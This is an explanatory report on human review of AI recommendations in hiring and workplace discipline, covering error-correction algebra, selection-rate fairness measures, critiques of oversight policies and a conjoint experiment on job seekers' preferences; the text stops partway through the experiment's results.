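# Human review of AI recommendations in workplace decisions: effects on fairness and acceptance

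## Where people review AI recommendations at work, and what "fair" and "accepted" mean

In human review of AI recommendations, software proposes a decision about an applicant or a worker, and a person, usually a recruiter or a manager, looks at the proposal before it takes effect and can override it by deciding differently. The recommendation may be a score, a rank, a label such as "not suitable" or a complete proposed decision. Employers that use AI to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss people often point to this practice, also called keeping a human in the loop, as a safeguard. A reviewer can make these decisions fairer without making people more willing to accept them, or the reverse.

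*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes in detail a simple case at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, where Kaya works. The company's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates to fill other firms' vacancies. Since 2023, a recruiter who opens a vacancy first sees a list of candidates picked by software. The software scores how well the text of each CV matches the text of the job advertisement and lists the highest scorers. It learned to score matches from the feedback of candidates whom recruiters had contacted in the past. The recruiter can work through the list and then search the database by hand for more people, or skip the list and search by hand from the start. On average, a recruiter contacts about 23 candidates per vacancy. Jobindex does not know which of them the employer hires, so "selected" here means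 that a recruiter contacted the candidate.

### The same arrangement after hiring

Managers of existing staff use similar tools. Software can turn sales, error or attendance records into a proposed performance rating, which a manager confirms or changes. The rating may then lead to a proposed bonus. In discipline, a system may flag a worker whose output has fallen below a target and leave the manager to choose between a warning, a conversation and no action. Enough flags can lead to a proposal to dismiss the worker. Software that does part or all of a task managers used to do is called algorithmic management. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of employers in six countries, covers 15 such uses, including setting workers' targets, rewarding good performance and sanctioning poor performance. Most current tools assist managers rather than fully automate the decision,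 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

Results from hiring may not carry over to discipline and dismissal, because reviewers in the two settings differ in how well they know the people they are judging. A recruiter picks a few people out of many strangers and knows little about them beyond the file. A manager who reviews a proposed warning usually knows the worker, and may know that a machine broke down that week or that the worker was covering for a colleague. The manager therefore has more information for correcting the software, but also more personal likes and dislikes that could affect the decision.

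### Four ways to divide the decision

"A human makes the final decision" can describe quite different arrangements. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked job seekers about three arrangements (AI suggests, AI screens, AI decides alone). They treated appeal to a human as a right that an employer can add to any of the three. For most purposes it helps to count appeal against an automated decision as a separate arrangement.

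| Arrangement | What happens | Whose case a person looks at |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Software scores or ranks people and a human decides | Anyone the reviewer chooses to look at |
| AI screens | Software rejects some people and a human decides among the rest | Only those who passed the screen |
| Human review on appeal | Software decides and a human looks again if someone objects | Only those who appeal |
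| AI decides alone | Software decides | Nobody |

When AI screens job applicants, nobody reviews the ones it rejects. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them are qualified, and the software passes 150 applicants to a recruiter but wrongly rejects 20 of the qualified ones. The recruiter cannot recover those 20, however carefully they read the 150 files. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone who got the job, even though the software alone rejected 850 applicants.

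Wrongful rejections of this kind seem to be common. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Among those whose firms had recruitment management software, over 90% used it to sort or weed out applicants, and 88% agreed that this screening turns away qualified people whose resumes don't exactly match the job description. The survey predates the spread of large language models, which can match a resume to a job without looking for identical words, so the reasons for wrongful rejection may have changed. A better screen wrongly rejects fewer applicants, but recruiters still don't see the ones it does.

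The distinction between advising and screening is also less clear than it looks in the table. A ranking screens out candidates if the reviewer stops reading partway down. At Jobindex, recruiters view about 106 CVs per vacancy, a tiny part of the database, but they can search beyond the recommended list and find people the software missed. A recruiter with 2,000 applications and only an afternoon to review them may be allowed to do the same but have little time for it.

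Appeals help only people who learn that they were rejected, know that they can object and take the trouble to do so. They also don't correct cases where the software wrongly favoured someone, since that person has no reason to complain.

### Two meanings of "fair" and two of "accepted"

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or process is when researchers ask them. Outcome fairness is whether comparable people from different groups are selected, rejected or punished at similar rates, which researchers measure by counting decisions. A company could add a reviewer who agrees with every AI recommendation, and applicants might well rate the process as fairer even though no outcomes had changed. Conversely, a careful reviewer may even out results between men and women while applicants continue to distrust the process.

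Perceptions of fairness also vary. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Choung and colleagues in which online participants saw AI as fairer than humans in hiring, and one by Cai and colleagues in which applicants tended to see AI screening of resumes as less fair than human screening. In the survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, US managers commonly believed that algorithmic management tools reduce bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These findings are all about opinions, so they don't establish how the tools treat different groups.

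Much of the research on perceptions uses procedural justice, the fairness of how someone makes a decision as distinct from what they decide. A chance to be heard and a right to have the decision reviewed are parts of the procedure. People may value them because they lead to better decisions, or for their own sake.

Acceptance also means different things for the people judged and for the reviewers. For an applicant or a worker, it means being willing to go through the process or to abide by its result. Wang and colleagues showed job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which one they would prefer to be evaluated by. They also cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, and a 2025 Pew survey in which workers were still more worried than hopeful about AI at work.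 Bystanders' answers are a weaker guide, because the people a decision is about react differently from those who only observe it.

For a reviewer, acceptance means being willing to use the AI at all. Jobindex recruiters decide for each vacancy whether to look at the recommended list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seems. Recruiters may like software that saves them hours, even if the applicants it ranks would prefer that it not be used.

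### The selection-rate ratio and the 80% rule

The usual measure of outcome fairness is the selection-rate ratio: one group's selection rate divided by another's. In symbols, with a and b as the two groups,

ratio = P(selected | group a) / P(selected | group b).

If 30 of 200 women and 60 of 300 men who apply get an interview, the women's interview rate is 15% and the men's is 20%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

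A common test in the United States is the four-fifths, or 80%, rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Federal agencies adopted these guidelines in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. The women's selection rate in the example is just below this threshold. EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) addressed adverse impact in AI selection tools, and the law firm Duane Morris' *EEOC Litigation Review* (2024) describes the rule in that document as a general rule of thumb.

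The rule is rough. With small numbers, one decision can change the ratio a lot. If an employer selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. With large numbers, the rule can miss a real difference. If the employer selects 10% of 50,000 male applicants and 9% of 50,000 female applicants, the ratio is 0.9, which passes easily, but 500 fewer women than men are selected, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

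The rule also works poorly for punishments. Suppose a firm dismisses 2% of one group and 4% of another. Comparing the shares of people who keep their jobs gives 96/98, or about 0.98, so there appears to be no problem, even though the second group is dismissed at twice the rate of the first. For discipline and dismissal, it is therefore better to compare the rates of punishment directly.

Human review also complicates measuring fairness, because the result depends on which stage is measured. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job. The software passes 40 women and 80 men, and a recruiter then interviews a quarter of those who passed in each group, 10 women and 20 men. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1 at the recruiter's stage but 0.5 over the whole process. An auditor who checked only the recruiter's stage would find no disparity, while one who checked only the whole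 process might blame the recruiter for a disparity the software caused.

A plain ratio of selection rates doesn't account for qualifications, either. Kaya and Bogers use a version that compares selection rates only among qualified candidates. This is closer to what most people mean by treating comparable people alike, but someone has to decide who counts as qualified, and that judgement can itself be biased. Kaya and Bogers also warn that the 80% threshold comes from US practice and may not suit Europe.

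Even in the United States, its official standing is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, and National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. The statute remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue over unequal selection rates. Researchers can also keep using the ratio, since calculating it doesn't require an agency's approval.

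### How a review can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available information shows that it is wrong. For example, a recruiter might reject an applicant because the software marked them as lacking a licence, even though the licence is listed on the second page of their resume. A reviewer who had no way to spot the mistake also made an error, but it was not automation bias.

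Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. In a 2015 study that Wang and colleagues cite, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. A reviewer with this tendency overrides sound recommendations along with bad ones. Whether overriding helps therefore depends on which recommendations the reviewer changes, so overriding alone doesn't show that the review was good.

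Rubber-stamping means approving AI recommendations without an assessment that could have led to a different decision. It may result from automation bias, an hourly quota of files, a screen that shows a score without reasons, or a boss who dislikes overrides. A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who approves 98 out of 100 recommendations may have read every file and found those 98 correct. The difference between rubber-stamping and considered agreement matters because some laws require reviewers to do more than sign off, and because the override rate is often the only figure an employer has.

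### How common these tools are

The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a US professional body, surveyed 2,040 HR professionals in February 2025 and reported that 43% of organizations used AI for HR tasks, up from 26% in 2024. SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), based on a December 2025 survey, reported that 39% of respondents worked in organizations whose HR function had adopted AI, and another 7% in organizations that intended to introduce it during 2026. The lower figure probably does not reflect a decline, since the two surveys worded the question differently. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

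Much of this use involves no recommendation about a person. In the 2025 survey, the most common use in recruiting was writing job descriptions, at 66%, while 44% used AI to screen resumes. In the later survey, 27% of respondents reported any use of AI in recruiting. SHRM found that 56% said their organizations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, so few of those organizations probably check what their human reviewers add.

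The best figures on decisions about existing staff come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said that their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition includes ordinary scheduling software, and not all of these tools use AI. Tools that evaluate workers are less common outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance, and 14% reported tools that sanction poor performance. Among managers who use algorithmic management, the most common concern was that it is unclear who is accountable when a decision turns out to be wrong, which 28% reported.

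## Theory: when a reviewer corrects errors, and why people may value one

A reviewer can correct an error by overriding a wrong AI recommendation or create one by overriding a right recommendation, so review makes decisions more accurate only if it corrects more errors than it creates. For yes/no decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant, simple algebra gives the exact condition for this. Whether applicants and workers want a reviewer is a separate question. Psychologists have two main explanations of why they might, and these lead to different predictions about what happens as AI improves.

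### When review reduces errors

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let h be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of right ones. Because a yes/no decision has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. The errors left after review are the AI errors that the reviewer missed, e(1 − h), plus the errors that the reviewer introduced, (1 − e)f:

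errors after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f.

Review helps if this sum is smaller than e, which means that (1 − e)f must be smaller than eh. Dividing both by ef gives the condition

h/f > (1 − e)/e.

The left side is the rate at which the reviewer overrides wrong recommendations divided by the rate at which they override right ones. The right side is the number of right recommendations for every wrong one. In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be correct.

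Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% of them are wrong. That makes 100 wrong and 900 right, so h/f has to exceed 9. The table gives the results for three reviewers.

| h | f | AI errors corrected | New errors | Total overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50 | 27 | 77 | 77 |
| 50% | 6% | 50 | 54 | 104 | 104 |
| 5% | 8% | 5 | 72 | 77 | 167 |

A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and overrides 3% of its right recommendations reduces errors from 100 to 77. If the reviewer overrides 6% of the right recommendations instead, errors rise to 104, even though the reviewer still catches half of the AI's errors. The reviewer in the bottom row increases errors to 167 but has the same override rate as the reviewer in the top row, 7.7%. An employer that knows only the override rate therefore can't tell whether review is reducing errors.

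The more accurate the AI is, the more discerning a reviewer must be for review to reduce errors. The ratio h/f has to exceed 4 when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 19 when it is wrong 5% of the time, and 99 when it is wrong 1% of the time. If the reviewer in the top row gets better software, with an error rate of 5%, and h and f stay the same, review raises the number of errors per 1,000 decisions from 50 to about 54. In practice h may also fall, because people tend to check less carefully when they trust the software more.

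Telling reviewers to be more sceptical also does not help if they just override more of everything. A reviewer who overrides at random has h equal to f, which reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell a signal from noise, measures reviewers' ability to distinguish right advice from wrong separately from their general tendency to accept advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

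Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same theory to build a formula based on how accurate reviewers are on their own. They assume that reviewers who agree with the AI never change their minds, so a reviewer overrides a wrong recommendation only if their own judgement was right and they stick to it. This caps h, because reviewers can't correct mistakes they would have made themselves.

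Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions in 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. None of the tasks involved hiring. The AI was right in 77% of cases on average. People initially disagreed with correct advice in 21% of all cases, and then adopted it only 34% of the time. They initially disagreed with wrong advice in 13% of all cases, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. At these average rates, in every 100 cases people would correct about 10 of the AI's 23 errors but add about 14 new ones. That makes h/f about 2.5, below the 3.3 needed for review to help. Results differed between tasks, and in some datasets people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone.

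The people in those datasets mostly failed by sticking to their own opinions. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the AI had low confidence, the bigger problem was following bad advice. Participants who saw the AI's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected 39% of wrong suggestions (h) and 23% of right ones (f). In a yes/no decision, reviewers with these rates would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than 37% of the time. But the experiment's questions weren't yes/no, and participants who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. When there are several options, such as a warning, a conversation or no action, a reviewer who rejects the AI's mistake must still choose the right alternative.

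The formula also gives all errors equal weight, which is often wrong for decisions at work. Suppose an employer thinks that dismissing someone unjustly is five times as bad as keeping someone who should go. Then overriding proposals to dismiss does more good than harm if more than one in six of those overrides is correct. A manager who often blocks dismissals could lower accuracy and still be doing what the employer wants.

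Employers rarely know e, h or f. They normally see job performance only for the people they hire, so they usually can't tell whether a rejection was wrong.

### What review does to differences between groups

Similar algebra gives the effect of review on the selection-rate ratio. Suppose the AI recommends a share r of the applicants in a group. If the reviewer drops a share d of them and adds a share a of the applicants whom the AI passed over, the group's selection rate becomes

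r(1 − d) + (1 − r)a.

Suppose the AI recommends 40% of group A and 28% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. A reviewer then drops 10% of the recommended applicants in each group and adds 5% of the others. The final selection is 36% + 3% = 39% of group A and 25.2% + 3.6% = 28.8% of group B, which raises the ratio to about 0.74. The improvement comes entirely from the additions, because dropping the same share of recommended applicants from both groups leaves the ratio unchanged. The AI passed over a larger share of group B, so adding 5% of those applicants brings in a larger share of that group.

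If the reviewer adds people only from group A, the selection rate for group B falls to 25.2% and the ratio drops to about 0.65. Adding people only from group B would instead raise the ratio to 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The override rate could be nearly the same in both cases.

A reviewer can improve the ratio without judging applicants better. Someone who tossed a coin for every applicant would ignore their qualifications but select about half of each group, making the ratio of selection rates about 1. A recruiter might also be good at spotting talent that the software misses in group A but poor at spotting it in group B. If every applicant this recruiter added was qualified, the additions would reduce errors but widen the gap between the groups. An employer that cares about accuracy and equal treatment therefore has to measure both.

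A reviewer who sees only the applicants who passed an AI screen can raise the ratio only by rejecting a larger share of them from group A than from group B. To reach 0.80 in the example, the reviewer would have to reject one in eight of the group A applicants who passed and nobody from group B, which would not help the group B applicants the software had rejected.

### Why reviewers miss wrong recommendations

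Lack of time is the simplest reason for a low h. A recruiter with 200 files and three hours has 54 seconds for each file. That may be enough to see whether the score looks plausible, but not to check a work history against the job's requirements.

More time doesn't help much if the reviewer has nothing new to look at. A recruiter usually reads the same resume as the software, so a misleading resume can mislead both. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a mathematical model of how people combine AI advice with their own information, includes a related mistake called correlation neglect. People treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they know, even when both draw on the same evidence. A recruiter who likes a resume and then sees a high score may take the score as independent confirmation, even though both judgments rest on the same impressive-sounding job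 title.

Seeing the score first can also distort how people read the file. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as an anchor that draws people's attention to information that agrees with it. The paper suggests having reviewers think about the case before they see the AI's output, which seems to reduce the effect but makes people like the system less.

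Berger and colleagues tested a stricter version of this idea. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer either breaks the tie. In simulations on existing datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice, partly because the tiebreakers often made the same mistake as the AI. An employer that wants reviewers mainly as a safeguard against the software's errors might therefore prefer to give them AI advice, even though that is less accurate overall.

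Skill and attention also fade when people only monitor a system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated normal operation and left people to watch for faults. Operators lose skills that they don't use, and they learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which later generations wouldn't have. Studies of people watching for rare events found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

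Bainbridge also pointed out a contradiction in the reviewer's job. A company installs an automatic system because it does the work better than a person, then asks a person to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than the person can, and does so faster and more precisely, the person can't retrace its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most operator training. This resembles the algebraic result that a better AI needs a more discerning reviewer, but the algebraic result doesn't depend on the reviewer's skills fading.

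Reviewing job applications is less monotonous than watching a dial that hardly moves, because a recruiter has to make a decision every minute or so. But recruiters may get worse feedback. A plant operator soon sees the effect of a bad adjustment, whereas a recruiter almost never learns that a rejected applicant would have done well. Bainbridge's suggested remedy of letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift would be easy to apply to hiring. Recruiters could assess some files without any AI recommendation, which would keep them in practice and give the employer human assessments to compare with the software's choices.

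Finally, reviewers may spot an error and leave it alone because overriding is risky for them. If a manager approves a proposed warning that turns out to be unjustified, the manager can blame the software. If the manager cancels a warning and the worker then causes an accident, the manager has to explain why. If the manager's boss blames a wrong override three times as harshly as a wrong approval, a manager who wants to avoid blame will override only when more than 75% sure that the software is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that a duty to file a report after each override can discourage overrides, although accountability can also make people more attentive. Fear of blame reduces f as well as h, so it may reduce errors overall when the AI is very accurate and the reviewer guesses poorly.

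### Green's argument that oversight rules protect flawed systems

These weaknesses raise the question of whether laws and company policies should rely on human review at all. Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that they should not. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green wrote about public agencies, but noted that much of the analysis also applies elsewhere.

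Green cites research on automation bias and on people's use of algorithmic advice to argue that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, and when they override a recommendation, they often replace a good one with a worse decision. US judges, for example, frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the algorithm's output didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

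Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes flawed systems look safe. An agency can say that a person checks every decision instead of having to show that its algorithm is accurate and fair. It can also play down the algorithm's role when challenged. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a second opinion when critics objected.

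Oversight also shifts blame from the people who adopt a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose to adopt it had far more influence over the outcome than the officers did.

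An employer could do the same. It could buy a screening tool that nobody has tested for bias, give a recruiter less than a minute to confirm each rejection, and tell applicants that a person makes the final decision. If the tool turned out to discriminate, the employer could say that the recruiter should have noticed.

The best reply is that Green's evidence shows how oversight often fails, but doesn't show that it has to. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which people caught automated systems' errors. Green mentions one such case, in which staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its mistakes. Berger and colleagues found that people with AI advice were more accurate than people working alone, whether they were high or low performers. So if an employer's realistic alternative is a recruiter without AI,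 a recruiter with AI may be an improvement, even if the AI alone would make fewer errors.

Defenders of oversight also argue that it has other purposes. According to a summary by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, a 2023 paper by Crootof, Kaminski and Price lists eight roles for a human in the loop, including improving accuracy and limiting the damage from bad outcomes. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) connect oversight to fairness in three ways: people can correct bias and error, be held to account when software can't, and show empathy for individual circumstances. They acknowledge that reviewers may rely on the AI too much or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it.

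The appeal to accountability is the weakest part of this reply, because Green objects to holding powerless reviewers accountable. The evidence of successful oversight is a stronger answer, but it is compatible with much of Green's conclusion. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions, but would require an agency to justify its use of the algorithm in writing, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. Someone who believes that review works under the right conditions can accept that an employer should show that its reviewers meet those conditions. The main remaining dispute is whether a reviewer should count as a safeguard before anyone has tested whether the review works.

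Some of Green's objections would apply even if a reviewer corrected every error. If it is wrong to rate workers by monitoring their every movement, correcting the ratings doesn't make the practice right and may make it harder to challenge.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need causal power, meaning they can change the outcome. They need epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise a problem and know what to do about it. They need self-control, which exhaustion or a tedious job can undermine. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risks they are there to reduce.

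A recruiter lacks causal power if their overrides go to a manager who always reinstates the AI's choice, and lacks epistemic access if they see only a score and a name. A reviewer's intentions can also go wrong without anyone meaning harm. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. A racist reviewer of university applications, by contrast, could have all the power and knowledge needed to override the software and do so whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

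According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. This supports Green's complaint about scapegoats. A reviewer without the power or the information to prevent a bad decision isn't morally responsible for it, regardless of the employer's policy.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe these conditions in more practical terms. To notice a problem, reviewers need the right information and must be able to detect the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. To act on the problem, they need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, as well as enough time and resources.

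Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hiring AI that scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100. The software transcribes each applicant's answers, then evaluates the transcript using what it learned from 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound can cause transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager who sees only the score can't know that this has happened. They therefore give the manager a tool that warns of poor audio and likely transcription errors. After a warning, the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.

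In the example, the hiring manager shares oversight with a technician, who monitors how scores differ between groups over time, and compliance officers, who judge whether reported problems are really matters of fairness. The technician and the officers can both stop the system. This division addresses a problem the manager couldn't solve by being more careful, since a selection-rate ratio of 0.70 isn't visible in any single file. But when Gaube and colleagues worked through the hiring case, they found that dividing the work also creates a risk, because two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.

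The example is hypothetical, and neither set of conditions comes with a test of whether meeting it raises h more than f. The EU's data protection supervisor uses a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness (EDPS, 2025). An employer could check this by giving reviewers some files with recommendations known to be right or wrong and counting how many of each they override. These test files would have to be rare. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

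### Why the people judged may value a reviewer

Applicants and workers don't usually know h or f, but they may still want a person to review their case. Research on procedural justice offers two explanations, which Wang and colleagues apply to AI in hiring. Thibaut and Walker (1975) argued that people value a procedure for the control it gives them over the outcome. On this error-correction account, applicants want a reviewer because the reviewer might reverse a mistake. Lind and Tyler (1988) argued that people also care about what a procedure implies about their standing. On this account, applicants want a person to consider their application because it shows respect, whereas an automatic rejection suggests that they weren't worth anyone's time.

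The accounts make different predictions about what happens as AI improves. If applicants want a reviewer in order to correct mistakes, they should care less about having one as mistakes become rarer. For example, a reviewer might override 50% of wrong recommendations and 3% of right ones. If the AI wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, this reviewer raises a qualified applicant's chance of passing from 70% to about 83%. If the AI wrongly rejects 10%, the chance rises only from 90% to about 92%. If it wrongly rejects 5%, the reviewer slightly lowers the chance, so an applicant who cared only about errors and knew these figures would prefer no reviewer.

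An appeal allows a cleaner test because only people the AI has rejected use it, and they have nothing to lose. With the same reviewer, the right to appeal raises a qualified applicant's chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points when the AI wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, and by 5 points when it wrongly rejects 10%. This benefit shrinks towards zero as the AI improves, but never becomes negative.

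If people value review as a sign of respect, its value should stay about the same however accurate the AI becomes. Older research cited by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to expect this. Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that people judge a decision as fairer when they have a chance to speak, even if that chance comes too late to change anything. In a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve them much. A 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues offers mixed evidence. People valued being able to understand an AI's decisions at every level of accuracy tested, but rated this as less important when the AI was more accurate. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, job seekers did not value the right to appeal more when the AI made more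 mistakes, which fits the respect account better than a pure error-correction account.

The respect account would also explain why applicants might welcome a reviewer who never changes a decision. They might no longer welcome the reviewer if they learned that the reviewer had spent only six seconds on their application, since that would hardly feel respectful.

Another worry is that software ignores individual circumstances, such as when an applicant has a gap in their work history because they were caring for a sick parent. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of a disability or trouble at home, and offers extra time or support, where a rigid standard would have penalised the student. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues, which found that people don't always consider a process fair when it eliminates group bias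 but overlooks individual circumstances.

How much reason this worry gives applicants to want a human reviewer depends on how the AI improves. Software could become more accurate on average by making better use of the same resume data, and the applicant with the sick parent would still have as much reason to want a person. But if the software also asked about the gap and took the answer into account, the practical reason for wanting a reviewer would weaken. Some applicants might still want a person to hear their explanation because they want respect, not because they fear an error.

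## Experiments on acceptance: how people respond when a human makes the final decision

Job seekers strongly prefer a hiring system in which a person makes the final decision to one in which AI decides alone. In a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding a human decision-maker increased a hiring system's appeal about as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%. Earlier experiments on perceived fairness mostly found similar results, though the size of the effect varied widely. But in some settings, people take bad news better from AI than from a manager.

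### How job seekers chose between hiring systems

Wang and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of an option matters to people. Participants see two options side by side and pick one. A computer sets each option's features at random so that, for example, systems with a human decision-maker are no more accurate on average than systems without one. If participants still choose the systems with a human more often, the human must be the reason.

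The 1,919 participants were job seekers in the United States who had signed up with Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems. Six features varied:

- who decides: AI alone, a human choosing among the applicants who pass an AI screen, or a human who receives AI suggestions
- the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: 10%, 20% or 30%
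- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation of the decision
- whether they can opt out, meaning ask for a human evaluation from the start
- whether they can appeal to a human after a rejection
- whether an independent auditor checks the system for bias.

In one pair, for example, the first system let AI decide alone and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants. The second had a human decide after AI suggestions and gave an explanation, but wrongly rejected about 30%. The two were otherwise the same, so anyone who picked the second accepted much lower accuracy in exchange for a human decision and an explanation.

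Participants chose a system 32% of the time when AI decided alone, 57.5% when a human decided after AI had screened the applicants, and 60.4% when a human decided and AI only made suggestions. The table shows how much each change to a system raised the chance that participants would choose it.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
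| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

These figures reflect both how many people prefer a feature and how strongly they prefer it, so they don't show whether a majority prefers it. But the preference for a human seems widespread. Among participants who saw systems with and without a human, 77% chose those with a human at a higher rate, although eight choices give only a rough idea of any one person's preferences. About three-quarters of participants said that AI had evaluated them before, and a human made nearly as much difference to them (26.9 points) as to the rest (28.2 points), so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the preference.

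Participants preferred AI that advises to AI that screens by only 3 points. Both arrangements include a human, but no person sees the applicants who fail the screen. The gap was no wider when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10%, which is odd if people want a human to catch mistakes in their own case. Some participants may not have realised that under "AI screens applicants first" nobody reads the rejected applications. Whatever the reason, an employer could keep most of the appeal of a human decision while software alone rejects most applicants.

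Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues in which adding a human supervisor to an automated loan decision didn't affect how fair people thought it was. Wang's group suggests that its result differs partly because participants read that a human "decides", not that a human supervises. In practice, many reviewers do something closer to supervising, even when their employer tells applicants that a person makes the final decision.

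### An appeal was worth as much with an accurate system as with a poor one

Wang and colleagues found that an appeal made participants about 15 percentage points more likely to choose a system, whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. On the error-correction account, the effect should have been larger when mistakes were more common.

An experiment can be too small to detect a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none. Before looking at the data, the researchers therefore decided that a change of less than 5 points over this range would be too small to matter. They checked whether the 90% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, lay entirely between −5 and 5 points. For appeals, the estimated change was 0.1 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.2. The intervals for the opt-out (estimated change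 0.5 points) and the bias audit (1.2 points) also lay within these bounds.

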